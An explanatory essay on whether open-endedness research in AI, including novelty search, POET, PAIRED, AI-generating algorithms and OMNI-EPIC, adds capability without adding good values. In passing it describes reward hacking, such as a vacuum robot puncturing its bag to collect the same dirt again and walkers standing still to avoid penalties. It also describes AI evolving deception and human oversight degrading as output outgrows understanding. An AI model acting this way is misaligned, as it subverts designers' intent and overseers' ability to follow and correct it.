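# Does open-endedness research advance AI capability without advancing good values?

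## What open-endedness research is, and the claim made about it

Open-endedness research is a branch of artificial intelligence that tries to build systems that keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed goal. Researchers call these products artifacts, and they can be almost anything a computer can output, such as designs, programs, simulated training grounds, or agents (programs that choose actions and improve with practice). The field began in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes inside computers, and its ideas have since spread into mainstream machine learning. Several of its leading researchers see it as a possible route to general AI, which is roughly AI at least as smart as humans. Some of them have also written about its dangers.

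Researchers have not settled on a single definition of open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) gives a formal one. Roughly, a system is open-ended for a given observer if the artifacts it produces stay both novel and learnable to that observer.

Open-endedness research takes biological evolution as its model. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes life on Earth as the output of a single run of a single algorithm, which started with something like a lone cell and has been producing new forms for billions of years. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms, which breed candidate solutions by mutating the better ones and discarding the rest, typically run for a short time, perhaps a couple of days, before they converge on an answer or get stuck. Researchers in artificial life hoped for more from small digital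 worlds whose inhabitants only had to survive and copy themselves. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, self-copying programs shared a computer's memory, and parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites. Stanley and colleagues reported that by 2017 some of these worlds scored well on formal measures of open-endedness, but observers saw little more than creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster.

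### Searching without a stated goal

Most machine learning uses directed training, in which the designer writes down an objective, such as the accuracy of an image classifier, and an optimiser adjusts the system's parameters to raise the score. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) contrasts this with open-ended search, in which the experimenter sets up conditions under which many different things can arise and hopes that the wanted one will be among them. The experimenter chooses the pressure that drives the search by guessing what makes a process creative, and that pressure need not refer to the wanted result.

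The case for working this way rests largely on a problem that the field calls deception. An objective is deceptive when making measurable progress toward it leads to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart fails and escaping requires first pushing them together. Ambitious goals seem especially prone to this problem. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs, takes up an example from Stanley and Lehman. If somebody tried to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that did better on IQ tests, every bacterium would fail equally, and the breeder would have no basis for selection until something with the mind of a child already existed. Similarly, microwave ovens came out of work on radar, and a funder who had paid only for devices that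 heated food a little faster would probably never have ended up with one.

Lehman and Stanley's own remedy was novelty search, which drops the objective. The algorithm compares each candidate's behaviour with an archive of earlier behaviours, and the candidates that differ most reproduce. It compares behaviour, such as where a robot went, and ignores the robot's internal settings, because a near-infinite number of settings make a robot fall over immediately, and variety among those is worthless. Simple behaviours are limited in number, so a search that must keep finding new behaviours tends to drift towards complicated ones. In a deceptive maze, novelty search reached the goal in significantly fewer evaluations than a search that pursued the goal directly. It also bred two-legged robots that walked significantly further than robots bred for walking. Lehman and Stanley add that the method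 does not solve every problem.

Quality diversity algorithms reward performance, which a search for novelty alone does not. They keep an archive of the best solution found in each of many niches. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, the subject of *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user picks a few features of interest, say a robot's height and weight, and the algorithm divides the possible values into a grid. It generates random robots, measures each one, and puts it in the matching cell. It then repeatedly picks parents at random from the grid, mutates them, and assigns the offspring to cells by their features, as described in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017). Each cell keeps only the best robot found so far. If quality is measured by walking speed, the result is the fastest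 tall, light robot, the fastest short, heavy one, and so on. A mutant can also become the best robot in a cell far from its parent's, and Clune credits much of the method's success to this "goal switching".

### Letting the search make its own environments

Both methods search inside a pre-built world, which eventually runs out of new things to find. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, changes the world along with the agents. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it on simulated two-legged walkers that have to cross two-dimensional obstacle courses. A few numbers set the stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness of each course, and each course has its own walker with its own small neural network. A run starts with one flat course and one untrained walker.

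POET then repeats a loop. Once a walker scores 200 or more on its course, which generally means it can reach the far end, the course may reproduce. POET copies the course and alters the copy at random, so a stump might grow by 0.2 units or a gap widen by 0.4. It makes up to 512 of these children in a round. A copy of the parent course's walker then tries each child, and POET keeps only the courses on which it scores between 50 and 300. Below 50, the course is too hard for the walker to learn much from currently, and above 300 it is too easy to be useful. The most novel courses get priority. When the list of active courses exceeds its maximum length, POET removes the oldest.

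Meanwhile, each walker keeps practising on its own course. At intervals, POET also tries walkers from other courses, and if one scores higher than the course's current walker, a copy of it replaces that walker. These transfers matter because a walker can settle into a bad habit that more practice on the same course will not fix. Wang and colleagues showed how easily this happens by training new walkers directly on three courses that POET had made and solved. The best of five attempts on each course scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed to solve it. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles because they lose 100 points for falling but not for standing still.

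The only tasks POET can invent are obstacle courses. Clune notes that its way of describing a course cannot represent doors, swimming or chess. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which presents a successor, also finds that the original still has trouble balancing creativity against optimisation.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, put the general problem in formal terms. Unsupervised environment design is the automatic generation of training environments suited to what an agent can currently learn. The developer supplies an environment with some features left blank, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm fills in the blanks again and again as the agent improves. Filling them at random seldom gives an interesting maze. Filling them so as to hurt the agent as much as possible gives mazes in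 which nobody could reach the goal. Dennis and colleagues look instead for environments with high regret, which is the gap between the best reward achievable in an environment and the reward the agent gets there. Nobody knows the best achievable reward in advance, so their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent next to the first and estimates the gap from the two:

regret ≈ U(second agent) − U(first agent)

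Here U is the sum of the rewards an agent collects, with later rewards counting for less. A maze scores zero if neither agent can solve it or if both solve it equally well. The generator scores highest with mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot yet, so the mazes have to get harder as the first agent catches up. POET also avoids environments that are too easy or too hard, but it uses score limits that its designers chose by hand, whereas PAIRED compares the two agents. In both methods, people still decide what earns a reward inside an environment, and the generator only decides which environments the agent meets.

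### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune's 2019 paper proposes this line of work as a route to general AI. He says most of the field is on a "manual path", in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then have to combine the right ones. He lists dozens of candidate building blocks, from components for processing images to a grasp of other minds, and thinks combining them might take an effort like the Apollo programme. His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would learn as much of this as possible by itself.

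The plan has three pillars. The first is an automatic search for architectures, the wiring plans of neural networks. The second is learning the learning algorithm, so that an agent learns new tasks faster. The third is the automatic generation of effective learning environments, which POET was an early attempt at. Clune calls this third pillar the least studied and probably the hardest. He also insists that an AI-GA need not use evolution, since other optimisers could run the outer loop.

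Clune hypothesizes that AI-GAs may be the fastest route to general AI. One reason is that hand-designed methods in machine learning have tended to lose to learned ones once enough data and computing power became available, as happened in computer vision around 2012. Another is that a simple approach that can absorb enormous amounts of computation should improve as computation gets cheaper. His third reason is that evolution has already produced human intelligence, so at least one process of this general kind is known to work, although it needed a planet and billions of years. This is much better evidence that an AI-GA is possible than that it would be fast. Clune acknowledges that nobody knows how much computation an AI-GA would take, and he holds his prediction with "high uncertainty". He expects the manual path to give better systems in the near to middle term, but argues that even a 1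 to 5 per cent chance that AI-GAs produce general AI first would justify a corresponding share of investment.

An AI-GA is not necessarily open-ended, since it could aim at a fixed target, such as passing the Turing test, and stop on reaching it. An open-ended system, in turn, could produce new music forever without becoming generally intelligent. For a goal as ambitious as general AI, Clune favours an open-ended AI-GA because he doubts that anyone can write down a usable objective for intelligence. The system would keep generating and solving challenges until general AI appeared among the solutions, and people would recognise it when they saw it. The plan therefore doesn't require anyone to define intelligence in advance. It also doesn't, by itself, require anyone to specify what the AI should want.

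The two paths look less distinct now than they did in 2019. Hughes and colleagues propose combining open-ended search with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of human text and images. These models could guide the search towards discoveries that people find relevant. Clune still works on AI-generating algorithms. His essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* equates them with self-improving AI and mentions that he has co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on it.

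### The claim in four steps

The objection to open-endedness research is that it mainly advances AI capability and does little or nothing for alignment. Capability here means how well a system can achieve goals, whatever they are. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its designers intend and people can endorse.

1. What open-ended systems select for contains no term for good values.
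2. Across many different environments selection favours skill, and it favours no particular set of values.
3. The results of open-ended search are harder to steer than the results of directed training.
4. Research that advances capability more than safety should go slower, or safety work should accompany it.

The claim combines points made by several writers, who do not all draw the same conclusion from them, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole claim to any one writer.

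Ecoffet and colleagues come closest to the first step. They treat biological evolution, for the sake of argument, as if somebody had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its actual incentive, to survive and reproduce, "seemingly encodes nothing" about that aim. The algorithms above fit this description. Novelty search rewards being different, and POET's walkers earn points for moving forward and lose a few for tilting and straining their motors. But PAIRED works with any reward a developer supplies, including one that penalizes harm. The part of the system that picks environments or scores novelty has no term for values, but the first step holds for a whole system only if the reward inside the environments leaves values out too. An image classifier's accuracy score also has no term for good values, so the omission is not unique to open-ended search.

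The second step borrows from the orthogonality thesis, the view that how well an agent can optimise and what it optimises can vary independently. Ecoffet and colleagues discuss the thesis and think it has fairly strong philosophical support. But the thesis is only that a very capable agent could have almost any goal. It doesn't cover which goals a given kind of selection makes likely, and the second step depends on that. POET's transfers are a small-scale example of what the step describes, since a walker takes over a new course only because it scores higher there. Whether the same would hold for agents in richer worlds depends on what those worlds have in common. If nearly all of them rewarded cooperation, selection might favour something that looked much like a value.

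The first two steps could also apply to much directed training, so the comparison depends on the third. Ecoffet and colleagues observe that in directed training the objective is nearly always a direct translation of what the designer wants, whereas the designer of an open-ended search sets incentives for a whole system of innovation, much as a regulator does for an economy. They suggest that this may make safety harder to achieve. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) also lists alignment, predictability and control among the difficulties of open-ended systems. Clune agrees that an AI-GA's values are less likely to match ours, but he compares it with a machine that people build piece by piece and therefore understand, which is different from directed training. He concedes that existing neural networks are already very hard to understand, and that it might make no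 difference if an AI-GA is even harder to understand.

The fourth step of the claim moves from what these systems are like to what people should do about them. It demands that safety work accompany the research and that the research slow down, and the sources support the first demand much better than the second. Clune calls safety research specific to AI-GAs essential, and *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* asks for action from industry, academic researchers, governments and funders. Both fit the first demand. Clune does not ask for a slowdown. He asks for more investment in AI-GAs, and he continues to build them because he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks and believes that somebody will build them anyway. A person can therefore accept much of the first three steps and still reject part of the fourth.

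People sometimes make a stronger claim, that open-endedness tends to make AI malign. Clune describes how this could happen. A researcher who copied the "red in tooth and claw" competition of natural evolution might end up with an AI that has human vices such as violence, hatred and deception, because those traits helped its ancestors survive in the simulated world. This worry is serious, but it depends on a particular choice of incentives, and a different choice might avoid it. The four steps don't require a cruel environment. They would apply equally to a peaceful world of puzzles, where the fear would be of a very able system with more or less arbitrary aims. A friendly open-ended system would be a counterexample to the claim that such systems come out malign, but it would count against the four steps only if somebody could show that the search itself had favoured friendliness, rather than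 producing it by luck.

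## Novelty and learnability, and the argument that superhuman AI needs them

The first step of the claim is that the selection criteria of open-ended systems include no term for good values. One way to test this is to examine the formal definition that Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024, which tries to capture what all open-ended systems have in common. They also use it to argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, so if the definition leaves out values, the omission could matter well beyond open-endedness research. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) counts the definition among the formal accounts of open-endedness but concludes that the field still lacks a rigorous one.

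### The two conditions

An observer watches a system produce artifacts one at a time. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer forms a statistical model of the system and uses it to predict a later artifact, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far off the prediction is, and E below denotes the average over any randomness in the system.

The artifacts are novel to the observer if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

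In words, suppose the observer stops learning at some point but keeps predicting. However hard an upcoming artifact is to predict, a harder one comes later. The artifacts are learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability means that the observer can predict any given artifact better after seeing more of the artifacts that came before it. A system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

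The two conditions are compatible, even though one requires growing surprise and the other shrinking surprise. For example, suppose the loss is ℓ(t, T) = T − t, the number of steps from the last artifact seen to the one predicted.

| Artifacts seen so far | Loss for T = 5 | Loss for T = 6 | Loss for T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| t = 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| t = 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each row shows the losses for an observer who stopped learning after t artifacts. Novelty means that these losses keep growing along the row without limit. After two artifacts, for example, the loss is 3 for the fifth artifact and 4 for the sixth. Each column shows the loss for a single artifact as the observer sees more of its predecessors. Learnability means that this loss falls, as it does for the fifth artifact, from 3 after the observer has seen two artifacts to 1 after four.

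Hughes and colleagues use a television to show what the conditions rule out. Suppose the screen shows uniform random noise. The observer gradually learns that every value is equally likely, and after that there is nothing left to learn. The next frame is still unpredictable, but later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the television fails the novelty condition. Now suppose a remote control keeps switching the television to a new channel with an arbitrary pattern. Every switch is a surprise, but the old channels hold no information about the next one, so watching for longer doesn't help the observer predict it, and the television fails the learnability condition.

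Few real systems would strictly meet the learnability condition, because a single uninformative artifact breaks it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, which only requires the probability that the loss fails to fall to stay below some small number δ. They also restate the definition in terms of compression. Artifacts are novel if an observer who has stopped learning needs ever longer descriptions to record them, and learnable if a longer history shortens the descriptions. They conjecture that the compression version is equivalent to the original under suitable conditions.

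### Who is watching

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft to show that novelty and learnability depend on the observer. A mouse might find each design new but could never learn the principles behind it. An aerospace engineering student would find the designs both new and learnable. An alien who already knew everything about flight would understand the designs but find nothing new in them.

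AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, is one of their main examples of an open-ended system. Its artifacts are the successive policies, or strategies for choosing moves, that it produces in training. Expert players find the moves surprising and learn from them, but a later policy then beats the players again. An oracle who knew perfect play would never find a policy novel. For an average player, the play of AlphaZero, the program's successor, at some point becomes too strange to learn from.

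The definition uses the loss function to represent what the observer finds interesting. A student who follows a laboratory's papers probably cares about the methods and not the typeface, so that student's loss function would count only errors about methods. The observer has to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system, since otherwise anyone could ignore the artifacts and invent more pleasing ones. However, *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies communities of language-model agents, points out that most definitions require researchers to name in advance the dimensions they will analyse, although an open-ended system can innovate along dimensions that nobody foresaw. A loss fixed beforehand could miss those innovations, including dangerous ones.

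*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition but notes that it makes open-endedness subjective. Hughes and colleagues answer that once somebody picks an observer, open-endedness can be tested experimentally. If the observers are people, researchers can measure how well people predict the system.

Observers also have limited time and memory. A person who reads ever more complex Wikipedia articles might find the series open-ended, but only until they start to forget the earlier ones. A definition of the derivative that they have forgotten, for example, gives them little help with the chain rule. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. One example is AdA, an agent trained on generated three-dimensional tasks, whose novelty starts to level off after about a month of training.

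### Locks and lock picks

To see whether benefit matters here, imagine a system that designs locks and lock picks in turn. Each lock resists all the earlier picks, and each pick opens the latest lock. The observer is a locksmith, and her loss measures how badly she predicts a design's mechanism. Suppose her losses follow the table above, so the system is open-ended for her.

Labeling each design good or bad would not change any number in the table, because the locksmith's loss depends only on mechanisms. One could call the locks good and the picks bad, since burglars use picks. One could also do the reverse, since a pick can let a family back into its own house and a lock can keep an innocent person in a cell. The system would remain open-ended even if every design were labeled bad. A system that designed only picks for locks already on people's doors could also be open-ended.

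Choosing an observer who pays attention to harm would not fix this. Suppose the locksmith also predicts how many burglaries each design will lead to. Her loss would then depend on whether she foresaw the burglaries, not on whether she minds them. A series of designs that led to ever more unexpected kinds of burglary, which she slowly got better at anticipating, would still count as both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues also require the loss to treat predictions and artifacts alike, which seems to rule out a penalty for artifacts that the observer simply dislikes.

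The definition therefore includes nothing about good values. This is weaker than the first step of the claim, which is about what open-ended systems select for. Novelty and learnability describe a system's output, and a designer doesn't have to reward them. For example, AlphaGo's training rewarded winning at Go.

Hughes and colleagues could reply that their definition excludes an AI whose plans people cannot understand. They treat people as the most important observers, and a system is open-ended for people only while they can follow it. This requirement has some value because people cannot give informed oversight of output they cannot follow at all.

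But people can understand something without endorsing it. They can follow every step of a fraud and still wish nobody had thought of it. Understanding a tool also doesn't prevent its misuse, since burglars can use lock picks no matter how well locksmiths understand them.

Learnability is also weaker than understanding, because it requires predictions to improve with experience but not to ever become good. For example, the loss ℓ(t, T) = T² − t satisfies novelty because it grows with T, and learnability because it falls as t grows. An observer who has seen four artifacts predicts the fifth with a loss of 25 − 4 = 21, and one who has seen nine predicts the tenth with a loss of 100 − 9 = 91. The observer learns something from every artifact, but the loss on the next one keeps growing. A system like this would count as open-ended for human observers while human oversight of it got steadily worse.

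Hughes and colleagues write that people should guide open-endedness towards knowledge that humanity can understand and benefit from. This makes benefit a requirement in addition to learnability, and they don't claim that learnability ensures good values. They also discuss steering as a problem that remains even when people understand the output.

### Models of what people find interesting

A designer can use something like the definition as a selection pressure. Hughes and colleagues describe a proxy observer, a component inside the system that guides it towards artifacts that people outside the system will find novel and learnable. Language models are obvious candidates because they have learned from huge amounts of text in which people mention what interests or bores them. If the models learned human interests from that text, they may have learned some human values too.

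Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) built a system on this idea, called *OMNI*. A learner in a rich world has countless tasks at the right difficulty, but most are pointless, like rearranging the silverware slightly differently. Researchers had tried to write formulas for interestingness, but learners tended to satisfy the formula without doing anything interesting. OMNI uses a language model to judge interestingness instead. It first gives more weight to tasks where it estimates that the agent's success rate is changing fastest. The language model then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring, and OMNI multiplies the weight of the boring ones by 0.001, so the agent hardly ever practises them.

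One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were too hard for the agent. The boring tasks were numerical repeats of interesting ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. In the median of ten runs, the agent learned 82 tasks with OMNI, 55 when learning progress alone guided the choice of tasks, and 4 when tasks were chosen at random. Of the 15 interesting tasks, it learned 14, 9 and 3 respectively. In a simulated kitchen, where a language model made up the tasks, the agent learned 13 with OMNI, 2 with learning progress alone and 0 with random choice.

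These results are good for capability but test very little about values, because in Crafter a task was boring if it repeated, combined or merely renamed other tasks. Other prompts specify tasks that are "novel, diverse and at least worth learning", but in the prompt for a third test environment, the stated purpose of the skills is to prepare an agent for new tasks somebody might give it. The instructions contain no condition about harm.

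In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) let language models write the tasks as computer code. One model proposes a task in plain words and turns it into a simulated world with a reward function. Another compares the task with the ten most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interesting. A simulated robot then practises the task, starting from what it learned on a similar one, and a separate piece of code checks whether it has succeeded. In one run the robot completed 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the system discarded one more as uninteresting. Robots that started from earlier skills had a median success rate of 63.2 per cent, against 36.8 per cent for robots that learned each task from scratch.

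OMNI-EPIC does mention values in its instructions to the task generator, which require that the generator's designs "pose no harm to humans and align with human values and ethics". So a designer can write a requirement about values into an open-ended search.

It is unclear how much the ethics line achieves. The later check for interestingness has no such line and accepts any task that meets at least one of its criteria, such as being fun or engaging to watch. Faldor and colleagues ran experiments without the archive of earlier tasks, without the requests for interesting tasks, without examples of failed tasks and without any mention of learnability. These experiments measured how diverse the tasks were and how many the robot learned, so they give no evidence about the ethics line. A study with 50 participants found 72.7 per cent agreement between people and the system's automatic judgements,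 but those judgements were about whether the robot had completed its task.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would only indirectly affect what the robot learns to pursue, because it acts on the tasks. One of the generated tasks is to destroy a tower of blocks, and the robot's reward goes up as the tower comes down. This is harmless in a simulation, but the robot learns nothing from it about which towers it should leave standing. An agent could become very skilled by practising on thousands of harmless tasks without ever getting more reward for holding back than for completing the task.

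Optimisation could also make the filter unreliable. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to go wrong once a system optimises against it, in line with Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They propose collecting new human judgements as the search continues. People could judge harm at the same time, which might help a good deal, but the proposal only covers interestingness, and people find many harmful things interesting.

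### Why superhuman AI might have to be open-ended

The same definition supports the larger argument of Hughes and colleagues, that superhuman AI needs open-endedness. It has four premises:

1. A superhuman AI can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, so it must be able to make new discoveries.
2. Making discoveries is an open-ended process, as the growth of human knowledge and technology shows.
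3. A model that has learned from a fixed body of data is not open-ended.
4. Improvement through scaling alone on passively collected data will soon plateau, short of superhuman AI.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the builders of superhuman AI have to add open-endedness, and they think the fastest way is to combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms.

An AI could be superhuman without meeting the novelty condition, which requires endless surprises. It seems right that an AI able to outdo people at everything would have to outdo them at research, but it could outperform every scientist for fifty years and then run out of things it could discover. It would still have been superhuman, but open-ended only up to a horizon, which is a much weaker property. A perfect Go player could even be superhuman forever while following a single fixed strategy.

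The argument also depends on who the observer is. AlphaZero stops being learnable for an average player when it becomes too good, and a superhuman AI might eventually stop being learnable for everyone. It would then be superhuman without being open-ended for any human. Hughes and colleagues accept that such an AI might go on judging itself open-ended after people could no longer follow it. In that case, the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended holds for a nonhuman observer, but the reassurance about learnability requires a human one. Both hold for the same observer only if people can still learn from the AI.

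The premise about fixed data follows the same reasoning as the noisy television example. If a model was able to learn the patterns in its training data, an observer can learn them too, and after that the model's output can't keep surprising the observer indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues note that this reasoning applies to an observer who can model the whole training set, and that a person, whose memory would fill up long before that, might still find a large language model open-ended. They add that developers retrain their models, partly on data from the models' interactions with people. A model's output also depends on what its user gives it, so an outside check on its answers might in principle lead it to ideas that its training data did not contain. The premise therefore holds most clearly for a model that learned once from a fixed collection of data and then works without any outside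 check.

Hughes and colleagues believe progress will plateau because they doubt that anybody could efficiently collect a dataset beforehand that would produce superhuman AI, though they don't rule out that such a dataset could exist. People seldom keep neat records of how ideas and inventions developed. A system that forms and tests hypotheses would gather this kind of experience for itself. The plateau was a prediction about the near future, so the years since 2024 should have some bearing on it.

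### Reinforcement learning and new mathematics

In those years AI developers came to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and shifts towards whatever earns more reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. One reason is that a program can check the answers to many problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examines a version that is a very pure form of directed training, because the reward is 1 if the model's final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise.

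This shift makes the prediction hard to check. The prediction was about scaling on passive data alone, and these models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their progress doesn't refute it. Their progress doesn't confirm it either, because developers might have turned to reinforcement learning after passive scaling stalled, or while it still worked, because reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve the models further. A fair test would keep scaling one line of models on passive data alone to see where it levelled off, but that would be very expensive, and a company seems unlikely to do it just to find out.

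The argument is that superhuman AI needs open-endedness because of the limits of passive data. But reinforcement learning on checkable problems is now a third option, which uses more than passive data and still has a stated objective. If it can lead a model to new discoveries, the limits of passive data no longer show that open-ended search is necessary.

Researchers disagree about whether it can. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compares models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models score higher when k is small, but the original models catch up and then overtake them when k reaches the tens or hundreds.

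As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the original model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt, while the trained model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 60 and the original model solves about 2. With 100 attempts at each, the original model solves any given problem at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, so it solves about 87 problems while the trained model still solves 60. Training would have made the model reliable on 60 problems and unable to solve the other 40, without adding any good answers that the original model could not already produce.

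*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to this reading. A model with hundreds of attempts may hit on a correct answer by faulty reasoning, so the paper proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which checks the reasoning as well as the answer. On this basis, it argues that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), however, cites evidence from Morris and colleagues in 2026 that reinforcement learning may work more by activating or rearranging abilities the original model already has than by adding new knowledge.

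If the sceptics are right, this form of directed training stays largely within what the fixed data made possible, and the premise about fixed data holds. Otherwise, the premise still describes passive training but has little bearing on how developers now build their best models. The two 2025 studies of this question came out in April and June, too early to settle what longer and more varied training would do.

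New mathematics should be a better test than benchmark problems, because the answers can't already be in a model's training data. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues cited FunSearch, a system that evolves computer programs with the help of a language model and had discovered new results in pure mathematics. FunSearch uses a fixed score for each program, as directed training does, and searches by variation and selection, as evolution does. It is therefore some evidence for both methods and doesn't favor either. Hughes and colleagues also described scaling this approach beyond specific domains as an open problem.

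If someone later claims that an AI has produced new mathematics, a computer-verified proof would show that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem was new or important, or that the AI rather than a person chose the problem. Unless the developer explains how it trained the system, outsiders also can't tell whether the result came from directed training on checkable problems, an open-ended search, or a mixture. An impressive list of theorems would be strong evidence that AI can make discoveries, but much weaker evidence about which kind of research made them possible.

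### Open-ended output from directed training

Some directed training meets the definition, at least according to the people who apply it. AlphaGo had one fixed objective, winning, but Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because playing against itself kept supplying stronger opponents. *ROTATE* (2025) uses regret to train agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and includes a formal argument that the method satisfies the two conditions. A model that learns from a fixed list of mathematics problems might satisfy them for a while, but the novelty would run out once it could solve them all. With a supply of new and harder problems, the novelty might last much longer.

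*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) instead calls intelligence closed-ended when people fix the task, the vocabulary, the objective and the verifier (whatever checks the answers) in advance. By that standard AlphaGo and most mathematical training are closed-ended, however surprising their output. The paper focuses on whether a system can revise its own concepts and standards for a good result. The need for such revision is probably the best remaining argument that directed training won't be enough. Mathematics and programming come with ready-made verifiers, but much of science consists of working out which question to ask and what would count as an answer. The paper also reports an argument by Genewein and colleagues that, if intelligence is a kind of search, a suitable open-ended search will produce steadily stronger general performance. That argument depends heavily on the search being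 suitable, and nobody yet knows how to specify such a search.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "open-ended" to describe both systems and search methods. Hughes and colleagues define open-ended systems only by their output, while novelty search and POET are open-ended search methods. AlphaGo had open-ended output without abandoning its objective. So even if every superhuman AI has to be an open-ended system, building one may not require open-ended search. The case for open-ended search has to rest on something else, such as the dead ends that Lehman and Stanley found when they pursued objectives directly.

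The objection to the research also depends on what open-endedness means. If it means novel and learnable output, the lack of a term for values is a gap in the description of any superhuman AI, however it is built, and it would be odd to hold that against one field. If it means search without a stated objective, the objection applies to this field in particular, but the evidence up to 2026 doesn't settle whether superhuman AI needs such a search. The less AI developers need it, the less the research adds to capability, and the weaker the complaint that it does so without adding good values.

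## Three things "indifferent to values" can mean

The second step of the claim is that selection across many environments favours skill and no particular set of values. A shorter way to put it is that the selection is indifferent to values, but that phrase could mean any of these:

- The selection criterion does not mention values.
- The values that result are arbitrary, in the sense that the process makes no set of values much likelier than another.
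- The training leaves the values that a system already has untouched.

Suppose a company promotes its salespeople based only on how much they sell. The rule doesn't mention honesty. But if the company sells used cars to people passing through town, liars may sell more and end up running the place, whereas if it sells animal feed to the same forty farmers every year, liars soon lose their customers. In both cases, the honesty of the senior staff depends on whether lying helps sales. The rule can also change people, because an honest recruit who spends ten years selling cars to strangers may gradually learn to lie.

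This happens because selection acts on behaviour, and values affect behaviour. Two equally skilled agents with different values get the same score only if both sets of values work equally well in the environments where the agents train. When they do, selection can't separate the agents, and which one survives depends on chance or the starting point. But values that raise the score will spread and values that lower it will die out, whether or not anybody planned it.

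If "indifferent to values" means only that the criterion doesn't mention values, the second step of the claim repeats the first. To add anything, it has to mean that the resulting values are arbitrary, or close to it. It can't also mean that training leaves existing values untouched, at least for a system that starts from a language model. Such a model may have learned a good deal of human morality from its training text, and if further training left that alone, the resulting values would be roughly human, which would be good news.

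### What the search rewards and what the agent wants

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels for describing the aims of an open-ended search. The last column of the table applies these levels to their thought experiment of evolution as a designed process.

| Level | Meaning | In the case of evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer wants | Beneficial general intelligence |
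| Explicit incentives | What the search actually rewards | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents in effect pursue | Food, sex and the other things people desire |

The ideal objective usually includes safety, even if the designer never says so, because few people want to cause harm while solving a problem. Things can go wrong between any two levels. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, because its explicit incentives don't capture the ideal objective. Hunger is an example of a gap one level down. It made our ancestors eat enough to survive and have children, but the surroundings that made it useful have changed, and in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

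A selection criterion that leaves out values gives no explicit incentive for them. Whether the resulting values are arbitrary depends on agent incentives and can't be determined from the criterion alone. Evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction, not for hunger itself, yet it produced hungry animals almost everywhere.

Ecoffet and colleagues apply the third level to agents that can learn. POET's walkers probably have no agent incentives, since networks that small are unlikely to want anything. So for most open-ended systems built so far, the second step is a forecast about more capable successors.

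### Why selection might favour skill and nothing else

The case for the second step begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could apply great skill of this kind to counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi. He allows for exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that strongly wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent for long.

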